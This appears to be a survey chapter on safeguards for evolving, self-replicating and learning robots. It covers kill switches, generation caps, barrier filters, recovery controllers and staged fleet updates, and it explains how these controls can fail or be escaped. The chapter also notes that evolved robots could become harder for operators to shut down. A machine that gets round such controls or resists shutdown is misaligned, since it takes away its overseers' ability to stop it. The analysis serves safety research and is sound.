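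Winfield's group has built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MiRo, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The group also staged an accident to try out an investigation, as Winfield, Webb and colleagues describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). In the scenario, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton gets into a scuffle that hurts a colleague, and later a box falls on the worker's face. Volunteers played the parts, and investigators who had not seen the events interviewed them and read the recorder's data.

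Every reading had dropped to zero at the time of the second accident, so the investigators could tell that the exoskeleton had lost power. The recorder showed no arm movement, but an unplanned fault had kept it from recording data from the muscle sensors. Without that data, the investigators could not settle a central question, whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The exoskeleton did not evolve, so the exercise tested only the ordinary use of a recorder.

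A recorder can help people decide whether to use a switch if someone reads the data in time, but it cannot halt a machine by itself.

### Safeguards for machines that copy themselves on the Moon

A production centre cannot control reproduction if each machine can build copies of itself. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) considers this case. Ellery's group wants to send a machine to the Moon that would copy itself from local materials until there were enough machines to build infrastructure cheaply. The machine does not exist, and by 2022 the group had printed electric motors but no working electronics.

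These machines would only need to make identical copies, so evolution would serve no purpose, and most of the safeguards aim to suppress it. Ellery and Eiben took the idea of several layers from the Royal Navy, whose ships have successive air defences in case an attacker gets past the first. They list six:

| Safeguard | What it denies the machines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Central mass production | Self-replication | Gives up exponential growth |
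| Salt shipped from Earth | Sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon | Specific to the Moon and would not work on Mars |
| Metals from central supplies near the lunar south pole | Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | The supply hub becomes a bottleneck as numbers grow |
| Fixed neural weights | Learning while they work | Printed circuits vary, so each needs some adjustment |
| Radios that only receive | Pooled computing power | Ellery and Eiben did not develop the idea |
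| Error-correcting codes | Inherited change | Slows evolution without ending it |

The salt and the metals are kill switches, one controlled from Earth and the other on the Moon. The machines would need salt to produce silicone, transparent glass and some of the magnets in their motors. They would need the metals for other magnets, tool steel and parts of their vacuum tubes. If either supply were cut off, they could not build complete copies.

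Like the switch at a production centre, these two proposals would stop new machines from being built without shutting down existing ones. They might also act slowly, because machines that had stockpiled salt or recovered it from broken machines could keep building until it ran out. Ellery and Eiben want the lunar system to recycle its materials efficiently, which would lengthen the delay. The delay is an inference from their design, and they do not estimate it.

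With fixed weights, engineers train the neural networks beforehand and the machines cannot change the weights. The group had shown that a circuit of two such artificial neurons could steer a small desktop robot around obstacles. But the neurons are analogue circuits, and no two printed ones behave exactly alike, so each would need fine-tuning after manufacture. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that this creates a quandary, because fine-tuning requires a means of adjusting weights, which they want to deny the machines.

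*Error-correcting codes* protect the genome while a machine copies it. The simplest method is to store every bit three times and take the majority value. If each stored bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the probability that at least two of the three are wrong is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. A Hamming code uses less memory. It adds three check bits to every four bits of data, and if one of the seven is wrong, a decoder can find and repair it. Ellery and Eiben suggest nesting several codes and perhaps storing five copies of each gene.

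### How many machines, and how many copying errors

Ellery and Eiben calculate the number of machines as follows:

P = Σ (1 + r)ⁱ, for i = 1 to m

Here r is the number of offspring each machine makes per generation and m is the number of generations. For the Moon they propose r = 2 and m = 13. Each machine and its two offspring make three, so the numbers triple every time:

| Generation (i) | 3ⁱ | Running total |
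|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 39 |
| 5 | 243 | 363 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,572 |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | 2,391,483 |

The formula gives about 2.4 million machines. If parents survive, the running total counts the same machine again in every later generation. The number in existence after 13 generations is then about 1.6 million, the last entry in the middle column. In later work, Ellery leaves out the sum and gives 1.5 million.

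Central production would lose this growth. A factory that made two machines per generation would have made 26 after 13 generations. To match the replicators, it would have to make more than 120,000 per generation, which would require first building an enormous factory on the Moon. Ellery and Eiben therefore conclude that full central production is impractical, although it is the strictest of their six safeguards.

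Rapid growth also means a lot of copying. The expected number of errors is the number of copies times the length of the genome times the error rate per bit. Suppose the genome is 10⁹ bits long (an assumed figure) and the machines make 2.4 million copies:

- At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which Ellery and Eiben call routine in space systems, the expected number is 2.4 million × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹, or about 2.4 million errors. That is one per copy.
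- At 10⁻¹⁵, the rate they consider desirable, it is about 2.4 errors in the whole population.

With an average of 2.4, the chance of at least one error is still about 91%. Using 1.6 million copies instead would reduce both totals by a third.

The number of errors depends heavily on the assumed length of the genome. Ellery proposes to store the genome in magnetic core memory, a 1960s technology that holds about a million bits per cubic metre. A genome of 10⁹ bits would fill a cube 10 metres wide. A genome of a million bits would fill one cubic metre and produce a thousandth as many errors, about 2,400 at the first error rate and 0.0024 at the second.

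A copying error is dangerous only if the machine that carries it still works and can copy itself. Freitas and Merkle discuss machines designed so that this hardly ever happens. A machine's genome can be a recipe, which lists construction steps, or a blueprint, which lists parts and their positions. Changing an early step in a recipe can alter the results of all the later ones and sometimes produce a new design that works. Changing a blueprint is less likely to do so. Freitas and Merkle also cite Eric Drexler, who argued that mechanical replicators are so brittle that building one able to evolve would be a separate and difficult project. Ellery and Eiben raise the related possibility of machines that any mutation would disable. If this worked, copying errors would waste machines without changing the population. The approach is useless for robots that people want to evolve.

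### A cap on generations

Ellery and Eiben suggested a limit for replicators similar to the one on human cells, which divide only about 50 times when grown in a laboratory (the Hayflick limit). The ends of the cells' chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter at each division, and cells with very short telomeres stop dividing. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) worked out how the limit for replicators could operate.

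Ellery proposes giving each machine's memory a tail of blank cells, one for every generation still allowed. Before a machine copies itself, it physically removes one cell from the tail, and its offspring inherit the shortened tail. The first machine starts with 13 cells, so after 13 rounds of copying none remain, and neither it nor its descendants can copy themselves again. Ellery prefers physical removal to a number stored in software because removal is more robust.

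This limit is reliable if each machine makes one offspring per generation. Making two requires a second counter to stop the machine after the second. If that counter fails, the machine may keep building offspring without using up another cell of its tail. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which living cells escape the limit on division. If a mild fault caused every machine to make three offspring per generation instead of two, there would be 4¹³ machines, or about 67 million, after 13 generations, 42 times as many as with two.

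Leaving out the second counter would avoid this fault, but a population with one offspring per generation needs 20 or 21 generations to reach 1.5 million. Ellery instead keeps the limit of two offspring and adds another safeguard, a computer virus in each machine's memory that would be triggered by an attempt to make a third. The simplest virus would set all the neural network's weights to zero, so that newly printed circuits had no connections. But thin metal whiskers can grow between electronic parts and might reconnect them. Ellery therefore prefers a virus that turns each network into one that can only output its own weights, which would leave it unable to control anything.

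*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) proposes a similar "kill" code, triggered when a new machine has mutated beyond an acceptable margin. It points out that the biological equivalent, in which damaged cells destroy themselves, sometimes fails. The trigger and the virus could be miscopied, like the rest of the machine.

The cap and the error-correcting codes also depend on each other. The codes are supposed to keep the cap intact across generations, and the cap is supposed to stop the copying before errors get past the codes. Ellery and Eiben recognize this circularity. Removing cells physically makes the cap less dependent on the codes, but the instruction to remove them still has to be copied correctly. Combining the cap and the codes matters most for machines sent to other stars, where nobody could cut off a supply of salt. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating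 Probes in the Solar System* (2025) again recommends the combination for such machines.

### Who would press the switch, and who would answer for the robots

A kill switch only works if someone is willing to press it. *Robot Evolution* warns that people may grow fond of the robots. Big eyes, appealing sounds or a certain way of moving could lead someone to give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or spare it when a colleague wants it switched off. Robots with those features would leave more offspring, so evolution could make the population steadily harder to switch off.

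Some people might also object to a shutdown on principle. The paper notes that robots that reproduce and have evolved share important features with living things, and that people might come to think they deserve some protection. Ending their evolution could then seem more like killing off a species than turning off a machine. The paper leaves open whether that view would be right, but containment could fail if an operator held it. One answer would be to agree in advance on the conditions for a shutdown and give the decision to someone who does not work with the robots every day, although the paper does not propose this.

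Responsibility is also a problem. Suppose a robot eight generations removed from any human design cuts up the tyres of a parked car. The engineers who wrote the mutation program never saw the robot's genome, and the staff who released the robot tested its controller before it began to behave this way. *Robot Evolution* calls such a case a *responsibility gap*, in which there is a serious risk of harm but no obvious person to hold responsible.

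To close the gap, the paper uses two conditions from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. *Tracking* requires the system to behave in line with human interests. *Tracing* requires at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally. The paper argues that central production and forecasting would do much to meet the first condition, since people could see what was developing and intervene. The second is unmet because nobody yet understands the evolution of physical robots well enough. Records of every genome and its parents would help by showing where a feature came from, but someone would still have to work out what it will do.

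Data recorders would be less useful for assigning responsibility than they might seem. Winfield and Jirotka expected them to be essential for establishing accountability. But Winfield and colleagues explain that in aviation, investigators may use the information they collect after a major accident only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. This rule encourages witnesses to speak openly. If robotics adopted it, courts would need another source of evidence about who was to blame.

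### The dispute over partial control

Ellery and Eiben considered a compromise in which machines could learn and evolve within bounds, for instance under a more prescriptive fitness function. They were sceptical, writing that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of control. *Robot Evolution*, which Eiben also co-wrote, instead recommends combining several imperfect human controls, with constant adjustment.

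The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The lunar machines do not need to evolve, so suppressing evolution has no drawback. The robots in *Robot Evolution* are meant to adapt to places that people cannot reach. Suppressing their evolution would defeat that purpose, so only partial control is possible.

Ellery and Eiben also overstate their case. Their own error-correcting codes are a partial control, since they slow evolution without ending it, and by the calculation above they can reduce the expected errors by a factor of a million. Partial control would be worse than none only if it led people to drop other precautions or build something they otherwise would not have built. That is plausible, but Ellery and Eiben give no evidence for it.

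Several layers of protection help less if one failure can defeat them all. *Robot Evolution* places the head count, the screening of newborns and the kill switch all in the production centre. A robot that reproduced elsewhere would escape all three, and its offspring might also lack a data recorder. Control over an essential ingredient could still stop those offspring from multiplying, as long as people supplied it from somewhere other than the production centre.

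## Legged robots that learn by trial and error on hardware

Some walking robots already use reinforcement learning, rather than evolution, to change their own controllers. Researchers have let them practise on lawns, mattresses and cobblestones.

### Why unrestricted exploration damages a walking robot

A learning robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called *exploration*. Most algorithms explore by adding random variation to the robot's commands. A bad command drove Khepera into a wall without doing harm, but one can make a walking robot fall. If the body of a 12 kg robot drops 20 cm, it releases about 24 joules, roughly 100,000 times Khepera's kinetic energy at top speed. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that falls quickly damage the hardware. Jerky commands also wear out the motors, even if the robot stays upright.

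Humanoids are harder still because standing on two legs makes them less stable. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two humanoids in simulation. Each learned to walk from about 13 minutes of experience but fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds, almost always before it could walk. Without the two features that made the method fast, they fell more than 2,000 times on average.

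Falls also take up people's time. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk in about two hours and 400 trials, without simulation. A person had to put it back whenever it fell or drifted too far.

### Staying inside the training area

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) set out to remove most of that work. Their 7 kg Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, with a separate controller for each direction. Before each trial, a fixed program located the centre of the training area. The robot practised walking forwards if the centre was in front of it and backwards otherwise.

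Simply alternating forward and backward trials would not have worked, because a robot may learn one direction faster than the other. A robot that walked 2 m in each forward trial and 0.5 m in each backward trial would leave a 5 m area on its third trial, even if it started in the middle. The program also ended a trial early if the robot was near the edge and heading outwards.

On a flat 5 by 2 m floor, the robot learned both gaits in 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. According to Ha and colleagues, the earlier method had needed hundreds of interventions to learn a single gait. Training took 5.5 hours on a foam mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because these training areas were smaller.

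To reduce falls, the researchers set limits of 15° on pitch (forward or backward tilt) and 30° on roll (sideways tilt). The learning program maximized this sum:

reward + λ × min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

If the robot pitches 20° against a limit of 15° and rolls 10° against a limit of 30°, the differences are −5 and 20. The program uses the smaller difference, so the robot loses 5λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. The program raises λ while the robot exceeds the limits on average and lowers it while the robot stays within them.

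In simulation, this version fell about 40 times during training, while a version without the tilt term fell over 100 times. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight takes many training runs, and on hardware the robot would fall during each one.

After a fall, the robot stood up using a hand-written routine. Like the reset at the lamp at Brandeis, this was a fixed routine.

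### Getting up after a fall

Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, replaced the hand-written stand-up routine with a learned one on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. To train the controller, they dropped a simulated A1 from about half a metre in random orientations and rewarded it for rolling upright and standing. They then froze the controller so that further learning could not change it on hardware, where it got the robot back up after every fall.

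The walking controllers also started in simulation, but they kept learning on hardware. On a lawn, the A1 at first made little progress forwards and tended to trip when it walked backwards. After less than two hours in total, it paced steadily in both directions. Learning to sidestep took less than 2.5 hours on each of three indoor surfaces, including battery changes and repairs. The robot occasionally left the training area, and a person had to reposition it.

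Smith and colleagues do not say how often the robot fell, and they compared their method with others only in simulation. The other methods adapted using what they had learned in training. They did well on familiar ground but much worse on rough or very slippery ground, where Smith and colleagues' method eventually succeeded by continuing to learn.

### Taking over before a fall

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a recovery controller that tries to prevent falls. It takes over from the learning controller if the A1's body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, tilts more than 15°, moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolls too quickly. In simulation, it hands back control once a simplified model predicts that the learning controller will stay within these limits for the next 0.16 seconds. The real robot did not have enough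 computing power to make this prediction, so the recovery controller stayed in charge for one second each time.

The learning controller loses a point for every step that the recovery controller is active. Without this penalty, it could learn to rely on the recovery controller.

Yang and colleagues report three tasks on hardware:

| Task | Training time | Falls | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk using less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than a normal trot |
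| Walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps instead of two |

The first two tasks needed no manual resets. During training on the first task, the recovery controller's share of the steps fell from 20% to almost zero. On the balancing task, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with Recovery RL, which uses a neural network to predict danger. The robot didn't fall with either method in the first batch of training for the narrow gait, but Recovery RL used its recovery controller for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for their method. With the other methods, the robot fell too often to complete one batch on hardware. In simulation, their method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the alternatives.

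Two design choices make the hardware results look better than they would with learning alone. First, learning adjusted only features of the gait, such as stepping frequency and foot position, while a conventional controller calculated the motor forces. Second, the real robot used a conventional recovery controller tuned in simulation, because it worked better than the learned one. The hardware results are therefore stronger evidence for a fixed recovery controller than for a learned one.

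Greater caution also slowed learning. In simulation, stricter limits on sideways speed and rolling reduced falls from 335 to 275 but cut the reward by more than half. The recovery controller sometimes failed to prevent a fall.

### Choosing from gaits computed in advance

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues restricted their six-legged robot's learning after damage to choosing from gaits already found in simulation.

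The program sorted gaits by the fraction of time each leg touched the ground, in steps of a quarter. Five possible values for each of six legs make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The program searched for the fastest gait for each combination and stored about 13,000 gaits in a map.

When the robot's speed drops, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures the resulting speed. It then updates the predicted speed of that gait and similar ones. If a leg is missing, for example, gaits that rely on that leg do badly, so the robot turns to gaits that hardly use it. The robot stops searching once a gait's measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

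The researchers shortened the robot's legs, cut power to them or removed them. The robot typically adapted in about a minute, after eight trials. With one leg missing, it reached 0.21 m/s, compared with 0.04 m/s for a standard hand-designed gait. With two missing, it reached 0.17 m/s.

A fixed list makes testing much easier. At eight seconds per gait, a tester could try all 13,000 on the undamaged robot in about 29 hours, and engineers could delete any they did not want. But those tests would not cover a damaged robot, because a gait that is stable on six legs may tip the robot over on five. The map ranks gaits by speed, so a fast gait that strains the motors would still be on the list.

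### What has improved since 2025

Learning from scratch has become much faster. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a 12 kg four-legged robot called HoneyBadger from about eight minutes of movement, without simulation. Including resets and evaluation, the best office session took 25 minutes. The robot fell 15 times and reached 0.85 m/s. The researchers also trained it outdoors on cobblestones.

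A person still had to reset the robot after falls and turn it round at the edge of the training area. The fall counts can also be misleading. Controllers that adjusted a built-in trot never fell in simulation but fell 38 to 43 times per session on hardware. Bohlinger and colleagues attribute many of these falls to a safety rule that triggered when a joint neared its limit. The controller with the fewest falls, six, had learned only to stand still.

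In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) automated the resets for ToddlerBot, a 3.4 kg humanoid. It walked on a treadmill while an industrial robot arm supported it with elastic ropes. If the humanoid tilted too far or pulled hard on the ropes, the arm lifted it and training restarted. The humanoid doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes.

The arm gradually lowered the humanoid until the arm provided almost no support. When the researchers instead kept the support high throughout training, performance improved quickly but collapsed once they lowered the arm, because the controller had come to depend on it for protection.

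Hu and colleagues also froze the controller's network and let learning adjust only a short list of numbers that represents the robot's physical conditions. When they let learning change the whole network, performance improved at first and then collapsed.

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) explains how a working controller can get worse in this way. It reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a model car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The algorithm used in these runs trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward each action will bring. A critic trained in simulation may overrate an action on the real robot. Training then reinforces that action, which takes the robot into unfamiliar situations where the critic is even less accurate.

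The remedy is to update the critic 20 times for every update to the controller, and to make the controller's updates smaller. Without these changes, training was unstable and none of the three robots improved. A freeze switch that stopped the updates halfway through such a decline would leave the robot with a worse controller than it started with, so operators also need to be able to restore an earlier version.

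Another approach moves exploration off the robot. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add random variation only inside a learned model of the robot's physics. The robot carries out the controller's preferred action without added noise. Their main experiments used a second simulator to represent the new environment.

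*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* ranks these options by physical risk. Learning directly on hardware is the riskiest, followed by learning on hardware with protection such as Hu's arm. Learning in a simulation of the robot's current surroundings is the least risky for the robot, but it depends most on the model's accuracy.

Learning over months remains largely untested. The HoneyBadger and ToddlerBot walking sessions lasted 40 minutes at most, and Smith and colleagues left lifelong learning for future work. People still had to handle resets and safety in the work by As and colleagues.

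### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is meant to rule out certain accidents entirely, whereas the methods above make accidents less likely. One common type of filter uses a *control barrier function*, written h(x).

Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose h so that it is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The *safe set* consists of all states where

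h(x) ≥ 0

The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The rule allows h to fall quickly far from the limit, where h is large, but not at all at the limit, where h is zero. Even if h always falls as fast as the rule allows, it follows h(0) × e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

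If the learned command breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted command, the u that minimizes |u − u_learned|² while satisfying the rule.

Suppose a robot is 1.5 m from a wall and has to stay at least 0.5 m away. Then h is the distance minus 0.5 m, or 1.0 m. If the robot walks towards the wall at speed v, dh/dt = −v. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −1.0, so v can be at most 1.0 m/s. The filter therefore cuts a learned command of 1.4 m/s to 1.0 m/s. If the command also included a speed of 0.3 m/s parallel to the wall, the filter would not change that part.

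The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer:

| Distance to wall | h | Learned command | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 | 1.4 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.4 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 1.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking. With α = 1, a robot approaching at 1.4 m/s would start to slow down 1.9 m from the wall and would then have to brake at 1.4 m/s². With α = 2, it would start to slow down at 1.2 m and have to brake at 2.8 m/s². The calculation also assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed immediately, but a walking robot may need a step or two.

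The condition does not depend on how the learned controller works. As with the Xpucks' collision avoidance, the filter therefore does not need retesting when the controller changes, as long as the rest of the robot stays the same.

### Filters on real robots

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a test on a four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot had to walk at about 1 m/s along a course 3 m long and 1 m wide, over a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. Without a filter, it consistently slid out of the permitted area. An ordinary barrier filter did not solve the problem, because its calculations did not allow for anything pushing the robot sideways.

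The researchers then recorded 5,000 steps of data on the course to measure how the robot slid, and built a filter that accounted for the sliding. With the filter, the robot succeeded in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably, and the data came from the same ramp as the test.

Choosing h is harder when the danger is a fall. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes safety filters for a Go2 jumping across a gap. The filters track the body's height above the ground, its tilt, and contact by anything other than the feet. In 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, a filter designed only to avoid danger rarely completed the jump. A second, which also aimed for the far side, often got there but left the robot vulnerable to failure during or after landing. A third also required the robot to stay safe after it arrived, and it succeeded significantly more often. With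 this third filter, a real Go2 crossed the gap and landed safely.

*Shield-Loco* (2026) instead simulates possible movements five footsteps ahead and looks for a plan that avoids collisions. It does this three times a second, so a person who steps in front of the robot may go unnoticed for a third of a second. The researchers kept the walking controller frozen, so the test did not show how the filter would work with one that was still learning.

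*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined filters with learning on a benchmark task with a four-rotor drone. With one widely used learning algorithm, 2% to 11% of episodes were still unsafe under most versions of the filter.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for unsafe acts | Nothing about any single action | The weight suits the task, and the robot survives its mistakes |
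| Penalty with an adjustable weight | At best, that the robot keeps to the limit on average after training | The measurements are accurate, and training settles |
| Recovery controller | A takeover when a measurement crosses a limit, but not a successful rescue | The takeover comes early enough, and the recovery controller works from there |
| Control barrier filter | The robot stays in the safe set | The sensors and model are accurate, h covers the hazard, and the robot can always carry out a permitted command |
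| Probabilistic barrier filter | A limit on the chance of leaving the safe set | Disturbances resemble those in the data |

The wall example shows how a barrier filter can fail even if its program works perfectly.

Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.6 m too high. When the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, the filter calculates h as 1.6 and allows the full 1.4 m/s. The robot hits the wall because the filter would stop it only at a reading of 0.5 m, which is 10 cm beyond the wall. An error of 0.2 m would only reduce the margin from 0.5 m to 0.3 m.

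Suppose the model is wrong because it leaves out a slope in the floor, and the robot slides towards the wall at 0.3 m/s on top of its commanded speed. Then dh/dt can be as low as −h − 0.3, and in that case h settles at −0.3. The robot ends up 0.2 m from the wall, inside the margin. If it slid at 0.6 m/s, it would hit the wall.

Here h measures only the distance to one wall, so the filter will let the robot walk at full speed into an open stairwell to the side. A second function for the stairwell would help, but with several hazards there may be no command that satisfies every condition.

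The other methods have similar weaknesses. If the A1's tilt sensor read 10° too low, the recovery controller would not respond to tilt until the robot was leaning at 25°, which might be too late. It also would not stop the robot from walking upright into a road, because none of its limits concern location. Reward penalties do not protect against hazards that the reward calculation leaves out.

Damage is also a problem for filters, because a robot that loses a leg, as Cully's did, no longer responds to commands as the filter's model predicts. The robot may need to learn a new gait to keep walking, but the filter also needs a new model to keep the robot safe. If a program learns that model, the filter is no longer fixed, and a mistake in learning could weaken it.

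## Robot fleets that learn from their own deployment

A legged robot that learns alone can learn only from its own falls. Robots that share a controller can learn from each other's mistakes, but a bad update can give all of them the same fault.

### The learning cycle

Fleet learning repeats six steps:

1. **Collect.** The robots work with the current controller and upload a record of each attempt, including camera images, joint positions and motor commands.
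2. **Label and correct.** People mark attempts as successes or failures. In some systems, an operator also takes over by remote control when a robot is about to go wrong.
3. **Train.** A central server uses the records to train a new version of the controller.
4. **Test.** Engineers try the new version before the fleet gets it.
5. **Release.** The robots download the new version. In a *staged release*, a few robots get it first.
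6. **Watch.** If the new version causes trouble, engineers return the robots to an earlier one, which is called a *rollback*.

Research papers on fleet learning describe the first three steps in detail but often cover the other three only briefly. A made-up example shows why the last three matter. A warehouse has 1,000 robots that each move 100 boxes a day, and an update makes them crush one box in every 1,000.

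| Who uses the new version | Boxes moved | Expected crushed boxes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in a test of 120 attempts | 120 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 10 robots for one day | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 robots for three days | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| All 1,000 robots for one day | 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

The short test would probably miss the fault. A three-day staged release would probably reveal it with about three boxes crushed, while an immediate release to the whole fleet would result in about 100 crushed boxes on the first day. But a staged release helps only if someone notices the crushed boxes and the first ten robots work in the same conditions as the rest. A fault that appears only in cold storage won't show up if all ten work in heated rooms.

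Fleet learning differs from on-robot learning in four ways that affect safety:

| | On-robot learning | Fleet learning |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before experience changes behaviour | Often minutes | Seconds to as long as the developer spends on training and tests |
| Inspection | Each robot soon has a different controller | Engineers can inspect one controller, if all robots run the same version |
| Rollback | Each robot needs its own stored copy of an earlier version | A server can send an earlier version to every connected robot |
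| Robots that one error can reach | One | The whole fleet |

Rolling robots back to an earlier controller doesn't remove any records that the faulty version left on the server. If engineers don't remove those records, the next round of training may bring the fault back.

### AutoRT: a fleet that gathered data

An early large example covered only the first part of the cycle. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind used 53 robots to collect about 77,000 attempts at everyday tasks in four office buildings over seven months. Each robot had one arm on a wheeled base, and more than 20 ran at once at the busiest times. Each person supervised three to five robots, or up to eight when the robots stayed in one place.

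A robot drove up to some objects, and a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, described the camera's images. A large language model then proposed tasks. In a second pass, a language model rejected unsuitable tasks and chose how to carry out the others. A simple hand-written picking program made most of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. A learned controller called RT-2 succeeded in 4.7% of its attempts, and people using remote control succeeded in 82% of theirs.

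Both passes used a list of rules that the researchers called a robot constitution. The rules prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book. The researchers adapted some of the rules from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but ranked a robot's self-protection above obedience because people might ask for tasks that would damage it.

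The rules helped, but not reliably. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the researchers judged 31 unsuitable. The second pass caught 17 of these and missed 14, and it rejected 28 acceptable tasks. Human operators turned down the 14 that got through. In a harder test, the researchers put people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals in view and prompted the model to suggest dangerous tasks. Only 27% of its suggestions were safe. After filtering with the rules, 15 suggestions remained, and 13 of them were safe.

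Ahn and colleagues therefore added controls that did not depend on a language model:

- A robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a limit.
- Each robot had a physical stop button.
- Each robot had a boundary that it was supposed to stay within.
- Unless a barrier surrounded the robots, a supervisor had to keep all of them in sight.
- Staff removed hazardous objects from the area.

Unlike the walls and cables in the early evolution experiments, these were explicitly safety measures.

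AutoRT's robots did not get better as they worked. The researchers later used the data the robots had collected to train another controller, RT-1, which succeeded in 3 of 24 attempts at picking objects from different heights, up from none. Google has since moved on to its Gemini Robotics models. Other developers have used robots' attempts to further train the controller those robots use. These controllers are usually *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands.

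### Recap: learning in batches

Physical Intelligence, a US company, trains one such model with a method called Recap, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π\*0.6*. The robots, which have two arms on a fixed mount, collect a batch of attempts. The company then retrains the model, and the robots use the new version to collect the next batch.

To produce the training signal, people first judge whether each attempt succeeded. The robot loses one point for every time step it takes, and many more if it fails. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the total points still to come. For an attempt that is going well, this prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left.

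Recap then calculates an *advantage*, which shows whether the robot's recent actions went better or worse than predicted:

advantage = points over the next 50 steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Fifty steps take one second. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts −500. If the prediction is −420 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 500 = 30, so the robot has saved 30 steps. If it drops the shirt and the prediction falls to −600, the advantage is −50 − 600 + 500 = −150. (Recap rescales the values, but the principle is the same.)

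The training program labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The model learns from both kinds, so poor attempts still help train it. During deployment, it is instructed to produce positive actions.

When an expert operator takes over to correct a robot's mistake, Recap always labels the operator's actions positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they add that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. A clumsy correction would therefore enter the training data as a good example.

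| Task | Attempts without and with corrections | Change in successful attempts per hour | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a double espresso | 414 and 429 | More than doubled | Above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry | 450 and 287 | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 and 0 in each of two rounds | Up 50% | Above 90% |
| Assemble boxes in a factory | 600 and 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

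The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight, and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

Retraining can remove a particular fault if people know to look for it. In one experiment, a robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers counted those attempts as failures, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

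An update can also improve one measure and worsen another. In box assembly, the first round raised the success rate but reduced the number of boxes per hour, and only the second round raised both. A test that checked only the success rate would have approved the slower version. It would also have approved a version that pressed harder on the boxes without spoiling them, and the reward would not have penalized the extra force because it counts only time and success. Rewarding speed may encourage rougher movement. Amin and colleagues mention that strengthening the preference for positive actions can make motions "overly aggressive", so they keep this setting moderate.

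Each round starts from the original pretrained model, which the researchers found helped avoid drift. A fault in one version's weights therefore does not pass directly to the next, although the new training set still includes the faulty version's attempts. The paper describes no force limit, safety filter, staged release or rollback procedure. The fixed mounts kept the robots in place, but the researchers do not present them as a safety measure.

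### Continuous updates

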